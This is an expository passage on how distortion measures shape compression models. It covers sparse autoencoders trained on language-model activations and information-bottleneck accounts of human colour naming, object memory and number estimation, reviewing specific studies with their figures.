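In a second version of the experiment, Korznikov and colleagues let some features occur about 20,000 times as often as others, to imitate the long tail found in real models. All four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. Omitting a feature increases the squared error by the feature's typical squared size multiplied by how often it occurs, so learning a rare feature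 reduces the error very little. With these frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features account for nearly 60 percent of all feature activations. A rare feature might still matter a great deal to someone studying the model, but the loss does not take that into account.

Two other papers find that sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations early and easily. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations, measuring reconstruction by how well the model still predicts text from the reconstructed activations. The smaller training sets already came close to the largest one on this measure, while measures of individual latents often rose and fell as the data grew. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can appear to have converged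 before autoencoders trained from different random starts agree on the directions. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier criticisms, including a 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues whose title is its conclusion, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*.

### Whether the model cares about the same errors

Unlike a photograph, an activation is input to the rest of the network, so researchers can replace it with its reconstruction and measure how the model's predictions change.

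*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an early finding by Gurnee (2024) that reconstructions harmed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same length did. Two follow-up studies instead took the random errors from the differences between pairs of real activations, and the gap disappeared. Whichever comparison is fairer, the two kinds of random error had the same squared length but different effects, so squared error doesn't measure how much an error affects the model's predictions.

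Engels and colleagues studied autoencoders' reconstruction errors in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear formula to predict each error from the original activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on another 97,000. The formula explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the squared length of the error, and 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the error vector, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. Activations that small autoencoders reconstructed badly were also hard for large ones to reconstruct.

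Error that is predictable from the input can be noise rather than structure the autoencoder missed. In the earlier example with two Gaussian coordinates, dropping the second leaves an error equal to that coordinate, and the input predicts this error perfectly even if the coordinate contains only sensor noise. Linear predictability shows that the autoencoder neglects whole directions, which is also how Engels and colleagues interpret it. Another of their experiments gives better evidence about whether the neglected part is noise. They separated the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error and measured how each affected the language model's predictions. Both parts raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the model was using information that the autoencoder had discarded.

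Researchers who care most about the effect on predictions can train an autoencoder on it directly. Braun and colleagues inserted the reconstruction into GPT2-small, ran the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and trained the autoencoder to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original output distribution and the new one. In a third version, they added squared error on the activations of all later layers. The table compares layer-6 autoencoders that have similar effects on the model's prediction loss, which is 3.139 without an autoencoder.

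| What the autoencoder learns to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Sparse autoencoders trained to match the activation needed more than twice as many active latents as those trained to match the model's output, for the same effect on predictions. At equal sparsity, both versions trained on the output caused less than 45 percent of the increase in prediction loss that the standard, activation-trained version caused.

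Layer 10 shows most clearly where the extra latents went. Its first principal component, the direction of largest variance, is almost exactly the direction in which activations at the first position of each text are unusually large. When Braun and colleagues replaced each activation's component in this direction at later positions with one from another text, the output distribution changed by a divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the top 30 principal components. The standard autoencoder still reproduced this component faithfully, and it had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from this direction. The version trained on the output and later activations had 2 latents in the same region and largely ignored the component after the first position.

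The output-trained autoencoder made a different kind of error: its reconstructions were much shorter than the original vectors, which squared error penalizes heavily. In layer 10, they averaged 15 percent of the originals' length, compared with 91 percent for the standard version. Even if a reconstruction points in exactly the right direction, at 15 percent of the length its squared error is 72 percent of the original's squared length. The model can largely tolerate this because it rescales activations before each layer uses them.

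A formula for small errors summarises the difference. If the reconstruction differs from x by a small vector δ, the divergence between the two output distributions is approximately

½ δᵀ F δ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the predictions respond to a change in each direction. Squared error treats all directions alike, as if F were the identity matrix. Training on the output lets the network supply the weights, and a direction to which the predictions do not respond gets a weight of zero.

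### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers often score autoencoders by whether people or language models can make sense of the latents. To check what these scores establish, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then wrote an explanation of each latent from texts that activated it, and tried to use the explanation to tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones.

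In many settings, especially with the larger models, autoencoder latents from trained and random networks had similar scores and reconstruction measures. The scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence. This suggests that the random networks passed on sparse structure that was already in the text. An autoencoder can reconstruct that structure well without finding anything the network has learned, which matters to someone studying the model rather than the text.

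Heap and colleagues did find a difference in which tokens activated each latent. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as expected of more abstract features. They therefore conclude that the usual average scores miss something, and do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They also mention an earlier study of chess games in which autoencoders extracted considerably better structure from trained networks than from random ones.

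Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they froze either the dictionary directions or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let the directions move but kept their cosine with the random starting point at 0.8 or above. With one architecture, the fully trained autoencoder explained 85 percent of the variance, the mild version 79 percent, and the two frozen versions 58 and 60 percent. In one setting, a classifier that used a single latent to recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news story, scored 70 percent with both fully random and trained directions.

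Another test tried to edit facts by exchanging latents, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still having its people speak French. A trained autoencoder scored about 0.72 to 0.74 at moderate and low sparsity, frozen random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, and the mild version scored up to 0.78.

The mild version comes closest to the trained autoencoder, but it is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The mild version can therefore learn a good deal, so the fully frozen versions are the better test. They do clearly worse than the trained autoencoder on reconstruction and editing but almost as well on recognising concepts, perhaps because, with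 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations and explicitly not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Human categories scored by variance

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and people group things. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, such as robins and bats among candidate birds. They then grouped the same items by applying k-means, which minimizes squared distance, to the embeddings (the vectors for each word) of more than 40 language models. The models' groups agreed with the human categories well above chance, but the embeddings only weakly reflected how typical people consider an item to be, for instance that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

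Shani and colleagues then asked who trades compression against meaning more efficiently. They state that no external relevance variable is available for concepts and use the similarity of items within a category instead. Their objective for a grouping C is

I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance of each item's embedding from the mean of its group).

The models' groups scored better (lower) than the human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues see this as a sign that language models compress aggressively, while people accept statistical inefficiency to preserve nuance and flexible reasoning.

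The variance term assumes that distance in an embedding measures difference in meaning. The psychology experiments provide categories and ratings but no vectors, so a human category has a variance only in an embedding from another source. The models' groups have an advantage on this term because the k-means algorithm that forms them searches for groups with low variance. For the source that emits −2, −1, 1 or 2, k-means with two groups would sort by sign and score 1 + 0.25β. A person who sorted the numbers by magnitude would use the same 1 bit and score 1 + 2.5β. The higher score would reflect the person's interest in a different property, not how efficiently they had encoded it.

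Shani and colleagues set β = 1, but the meaning of that value depends on the scale of the embeddings, because doubling every embedding quadruples the variance and leaves I(X;C) unchanged. The comparison does establish that human categories are not the tightest clusters in these embeddings. Whether those categories are inefficient depends on what people use them for, which a relevance variable would have to specify.

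### Measuring information inside a deterministic network

The information term in that comparison is well defined because a grouping has finitely many values. But for an activation in a deterministic network, I(X;T) is typically either infinite or the same for almost all weights. To see whether networks compress their inputs during training, researchers therefore sorted activations into bins and measured the entropy of the bin number.

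The measured information can depend heavily on the bins, even for a single unit. Suppose a unit computes tanh(wx) for an input x distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and its output is sorted into ten equal bins between −1 and 1. The measured information is about 3.0 bits at w = 1 but only about 1.1 bits at w = 100, because nearly all outputs then fall into the two outermost bins. No information is lost, since tanh is invertible. For a unit that computes wx, with bins of the same width, the measured information rises from 3.3 bits to about 10 over the same range of w. A tanh network would therefore appear to compress its input as its weights grow, while a linear network would appear to do the opposite.

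Later work addressed this by adding noise to the units, which makes I(X;T) finite and sensitive to the weights. The fall in information for the tanh unit is then real, because noise hides the differences between nearby outputs. But the size of the fall depends on how much noise the researcher adds, and ordinary networks have none. A sparse autoencoder with real-valued coefficients poses the same problem, which is one reason to count its active latents instead of its bits.

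### Predictions as the relevance variable

Training an autoencoder on the model's output changes the relevance variable from the activation to the next token. Let x stand for all the activations that the later layers receive, and let Y be a token drawn from the model's prediction. If the divergence is taken from the original prediction to the altered one, its average is

I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) + decoder gap,

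with the rest of the network as the decoder. This is the bottleneck's own distortion measure. It also avoids the collapse that occurs when Y = X, because a language model gives every token some probability after every text, and that is enough noise for β to select partial descriptions.

The main argument for this choice is that the network determines which errors matter. Rescaling a coordinate and inversely rescaling the weights that read it leaves the error unchanged, and a direction that varies widely but has no effect on predictions gets no latents. Braun and colleagues argue that explanations of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for performance directly. In their automated tests, the latents trained on the output and later activations were at least as interpretable as the standard ones.

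However, when Braun and colleagues trained autoencoders to match only the model's output, different random seeds gave quite different latents, whereas standard autoencoders gave similar ones. The reconstructions also led to very different activations in later layers, so the model may have reached the same predictions through different computations. Adding squared error on the later layers made the latents similar across seeds and brought those activations closer to the originals. But it also reintroduced a metric on activations and required choosing a weight for the added error, which Braun and colleagues set to 2.5 in layers 2 and 6 and 0.05 in layer 10. Training was also 2 to 3.5 times slower.

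The advantage of squared error is that nobody has to decide in advance which behaviour to explain. A feature can vary strongly in the activations and have no effect on the next token in ordinary web text, but matter in a conversation that the training data never included. If an autoencoder is trained to preserve the model's predictions on web text, keeping that feature doesn't reduce its loss. An autoencoder trained on squared error will keep the feature if it is common and large enough, whether or not the model ever uses it.

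The output seems the better target for explaining what a model does on familiar text, because the results from GPT2-small show that training on squared error can use much of a dictionary for variation that the model ignores. An auditor has more reason to reconstruct the activations when looking for information that may be in the model but has not yet affected its output. Even then, rare features are most likely to be missing, as in the experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, so the auditor might need to collect texts in which the suspected information would be common.

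## What human colour naming and memory show when perceptual noise is measured separately

The comparison with language models made human categories look inefficient, but it used distances from the models' own embeddings. For colours, there are distances based on human perception. In the colour space CIELAB, the distance between nearby colours tends to increase with how different they look. Researchers can therefore choose the distortion measure for a compression model of colour words before looking at the words, and then test the model's predictions against them.

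### Blurred colours as the relevance variable

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, tested such a model on English and on the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialised societies named 330 colour chips. The input X is the chip a speaker wants to describe, and the representation T is the word. The relevance variable Y is the colour as the speaker has it in mind, modelled as the chip's colour blurred by a Gaussian in CIELAB. They call I(X;T) the complexity of a naming system and I(T;Y) its accuracy.

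Y is thus a noisy copy of X with equal noise in every direction, as in some of the Gaussian examples above. The noise has a standard deviation of 8 CIELAB units. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, took this value from a published survey of colour-difference measures, as a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. It therefore doesn't depend on the naming data, but it is a general figure for human vision, not a measurement of these speakers.

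An example with four equally common colours, at 0, 8, 80 and 88 units on a line, shows the effect of perceptual blur. One language has one word for the first two colours and another for the last two. A second language has one word for 0 and 80 and another for 8 and 88. Both have a complexity of 1 bit, and without the blur both would also have an accuracy of 1 bit. With the blur, the first language still has an accuracy of almost 1 bit, but the second has only about 0.16 bits, because the blur hides most of the difference between neighbouring colours.

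An earlier model by Regier, Kemp and Kay built similarity between colours into the listener. Its speaker had an exact colour in mind, so the listener's error was log loss on the colour itself. The listener had to use Gaussians to spread probability smoothly around the colours that a word covers, much like the restricted decoder of a β-VAE. Zaslavsky and colleagues moved the Gaussian from the listener to the speaker's perception, and their listener applies Bayes' rule.

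### How close languages come to the optimum

For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues chose the β at which its naming system came closest to the optimal value of the bottleneck objective. They divided the remaining gap by β to get the distance from the optimum. They also compared the language's naming system with the optimal one at that β, using a mismatch score that is 0 for identical systems and 1 for unrelated ones.

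The model needs a prior for how often people have to communicate each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated one from the naming data and used a uniform prior as a baseline. They excluded 15 languages with too few responses from the quantitative evaluation, leaving 96, and tested each language with a prior estimated from other languages. The rival model in the table uses the same blurred colours but measures complexity by the number of common colour words, following Regier, Kemp and Kay.

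| Prior | Measure of complexity | Distance from optimum, bits | Mismatch in full naming patterns | Mismatch in each chip's most common name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From naming data | Information | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| From naming data | Number of words | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Uniform | Information | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Uniform | Number of words | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

With the estimated prior, the bottleneck does much better on the full naming patterns, which record how often speakers used each word for each chip. Its optimal systems have soft boundaries and leave some regions without a dominant name, as real languages do. The rival model always predicts hard boundaries. However, each pattern is an average over speakers, so some of the softness could come from people who draw sharp boundaries in different places.

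The fitted β averages 1.03, which Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret as a slight preference for accuracy over simplicity. At that point on the optimal curve, an extra bit of complexity adds about 0.97 bits of accuracy. But the value of β also depends on the assumed blur. In the Gaussian bottleneck, if colours had a standard deviation of 50 units along some axis, the encoder would start to distinguish them at β = 1.026 with a blur of 8 units, and at 1.006 with a blur of 4. β should therefore be close to 1 whenever the blur is small compared with the range of colours.

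### What the colour space contributes

A distance of 0.18 bits would mean little if nearly any sensible naming system scored as well. The gap can never exceed complexity minus accuracy, and that difference is small for any language whose words cover compact regions much wider than the perceptual noise. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore compared each language with 39 hypothetical versions of itself, made by shifting all its colour names around the hue circle by 1 to 39 of the palette's 40 columns. In 93 percent of languages, the real system achieved a better trade-off than all 39 versions. If the position of the names made no difference, the real system would be best in only about 2.5 percent of languages, or 1 in 40.

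This result depends heavily on the colour space. Shifting the names does not change how many there are or how much of the palette each one covers, so it mainly affects how they line up with CIELAB and the prior. If the hues were evenly spaced and equally common, every shifted version would score the same as the original. The test therefore shows that colour names follow irregularities in the space or the prior. Other models that reward compact categories in CIELAB might also pass it.

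The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. With the estimated prior, the two models predict each chip's most common name about equally well, so the bottleneck's measure of complexity adds little there. Ordinary rate-distortion theory, with mutual information as the rate and squared CIELAB distance as the distortion, would provide a more demanding comparison, since that model would also have soft boundaries.

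The prior also matters, since replacing the uniform prior with the estimated one reduces the bottleneck's mismatch on the most common names from 0.56 to 0.31. In *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018), Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this prior, their measure of need, from colour words rather than from records of what people talk about. For each language, they found the distribution of colours under which its words would carry the most information about the chip, then averaged these distributions. Testing on languages left out of the average prevents a language from influencing its own prior, but it doesn't remove tendencies that all languages share. The results with the uniform prior are better evidence for the perceptual part of the model, and the distance from the optimum is still only 0.24 bits with that prior.

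The model also wrongly predicted an early yellow category. As β rises, its optimal systems acquire yellow first, followed by black, white and red. The simplest languages in the survey have black, white and red as their main categories but lack the dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues link the early yellow to its prominent position among the chips in CIELAB, and suggest that these languages may be reasonably efficient without being optimal.

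### Later work on naming

Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, reimplemented the model and again found languages close to the theoretical limit. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), by other researchers, proposes that languages would become this efficient through repeated learning and use over generations.

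In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' naming systems were strikingly similar to human languages in how they combined accuracy and complexity, and this result depended on the networks communicating in discrete symbols. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming doesn't require humans' specific biological constraints. If so, the near-optimality of a naming system is weak evidence about how people process colour.

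A simulation can't independently test a model's colour space if it uses the same one. The agents in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, for example, received colours in CIELAB, with the prior and noise from Zaslavsky and colleagues' model. Their success shows that learning can reach that model's optimum, but it would not reveal an error in the assumptions the simulation shares with the model.

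*Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* instead uses the kind of object, such as an apple or a banana, as the relevance variable Y. Its input is the object's average colour in a photograph, so the objective needs no perceptual distance. The paper reports some success in finding colour classes and relates them to those of natural languages, but also discusses the method's shortcomings. If this approach matched human names as well as the blurred-colour model does, it would suggest that the names reflect both what colours are useful for and how similar they look.

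*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied the communication model to words for household objects and animals, and found that efficient systems capture aspects of a known hierarchy of animal names. As Zaslavsky and colleagues point out, only the space of meanings in their model is specific to colour. Each new domain therefore needs its own account of which meanings are close together.

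### Remembering everyday objects

Two studies from 2025 use β-VAEs as models of human perception or memory. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* (Zhou, Noh and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which people see pictures of everyday objects and later have to recognise them among new pictures and lures, which resemble a picture they saw. The data cover 1,152 picture-lure pairs. An independent group of participants had already shown which pairs are easy to tell apart.

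Zhou and colleagues trained β-VAEs to reconstruct the pictures under pixelwise cross-entropy, with 22 values of λ between 0.000001 and 10. They scored each pair by the average reconstruction error of its two pictures. This score barely correlated with how easy the pair was to tell apart (rank correlation below 0.07).

They also tried another error measure. They took each picture's features from several other networks and generated points between these features and those of the picture's lure. From the cosine distances between the points, they simulated how often an observer would confuse them. They then fitted a rate-distortion model to the simulated confusions and inferred the distortion it would have to assign to each one. Pairs with higher average distortion tended to be easier for people to tell apart. The correlations were 0.25 to 0.40 for features from image networks and 0.09 to 0.19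 for features from text descriptions of the pictures.

This contrast doesn't show that pixel errors are the wrong measure for human memory. The average reconstruction error of two pictures doesn't measure how they differ from each other. Two nearly identical pictures of a harp could be as hard to reconstruct as pictures of two very different harps. One of the image networks that predicted difficulty was an ordinary autoencoder trained on pixelwise squared error, which suggests that comparing the two pictures mattered more than avoiding pixel errors in training. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that discrimination has more to do with the relation between the pictures than with reconstructing each one.

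The inferred costs have a different problem. They come from cosine distances, and almost any theory of memory would predict that pictures with very different features are easier to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues argue that compression adds to the simpler cosine distance by describing a process and making further predictions. But fitting a rate-distortion model to confusions can't by itself show that memory compresses optimally, since every encoder is optimal under some distortion measure. A better test would check whether the inferred costs predict difficulty among pairs with the same cosine distance.

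The β-VAEs were more informative about errors. For each picture, Zhou and colleagues measured how the rate changed with the distortion as λ varied. In a group tested both immediately and after a week, people more often mistook a lure for the original when the β-VAE discarded more information per unit of distortion. The effect was less consistent in the other groups.

### Estimating how many squares there are

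In *A rate-distortion perspective on the emergence of number sense in unsupervised generative models*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) trained β-VAEs to reconstruct 50,000 black-and-white images, each containing between 1 and 50 black squares. The total black area was about the same in every image, so it did not indicate the number of squares. The paper reports reconstruction error as mean squared error. D'Amato and colleagues penalised departures from a target rate, which they set at 14 levels from 50 to 5,000 nats.

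After training, they froze each network and fitted a linear formula to estimate the number of squares from T. They also calculated the Weber fraction, a measure of the smallest relative difference between two numbers that an observer can reliably detect. The table includes versions that also learned to report the number of squares during training.

| Training | Target rate, nats | Average error in number of squares | Weber fraction |
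|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 50 | 5.08 | 0.39 |
| Reconstruction and number | 50 | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction only | 5,000 | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| Reconstruction and number | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

In a further test, the networks and human adults judged which of two images contained more dots. The networks with target rates between 300 and 1,000 nats came closest to the adults in how much they relied on the number of dots relative to their size and spacing. At lower rates, size influenced the networks more than it influenced people.

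D'Amato and colleagues varied the rate but measured reconstruction error the same way throughout. The versions trained on number come closest to using a second error measure, because their loss also includes the squared error in the number of squares. At 50 nats, this addition reduced the average counting error by about a quarter, so counting error depends on the training objective as well as the rate. The researchers did not test whether a different measure of reconstruction error, such as one that ignores small shifts of a square, would change which rates match human behaviour.

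It is also unclear how much compression the target rates represent. D'Amato and colleagues estimate that about 511 nats are enough to specify the position and size of every square in the most complex training images. At a rate of 5,000 nats, nearly 4,500 must therefore come from the gap between the assumed and actual distributions of T. Many of the rates that match human adults are above 511 nats, so the match doesn't show that people have capacities that large.

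Even the network with a target of 5,000 nats made larger errors for larger numbers, as people do. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern doesn't require a specific capacity limit. The influence of size on the judgements grew as the rate fell, so it is better evidence for a limit.

### Distortion measures fixed in advance

Comparing a language with shifted versions of itself tests the model only if the distortion measure is fixed first. Moving a language's colour names ten columns around the hue circle, and moving the colours' coordinates and prior probabilities with them, leaves its complexity and accuracy unchanged. A researcher who could choose the colour space after seeing the names could therefore make any of the 39 shifted versions look as efficient as the real language, and no naming data could count against the model.

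Because CIELAB and the blur were fixed in advance, the shifted versions could have done better than the real languages, but mostly they did not. The missing yellow category counts against the model for the same reason. Zaslavsky and colleagues could still attribute some other mismatches, such as the late appearance of pink, to errors in the prior, the perceptual model or the fitted β. Measuring more of these quantities separately would leave fewer such explanations. For example, one could measure how well speakers of a language distinguish colours in each part of the space and how often they mention each colour before predicting their colour names.

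The memory study also used features that its networks had learned without any data on human memory, so the correlation with difficulty was not guaranteed. That correlation supports the features as a measure of similarity, but not yet the compression model built on them. In the number study, the researchers fixed the reconstruction error in advance but picked the range of rates that matched people only afterwards. They mention earlier work by Cheyette and colleagues in which people's spatial memory predicted how well they estimated numbers. Such a memory test could be used to set each person's rate and then predict their number judgements.

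This kind of evidence can show which differences matter to a particular observer. If an animal confuses colours that people distinguish, modelling how it sees the same chips would require a different colour space and a different blur. Differences that are structure for a human speaker could then be noise for the animal.
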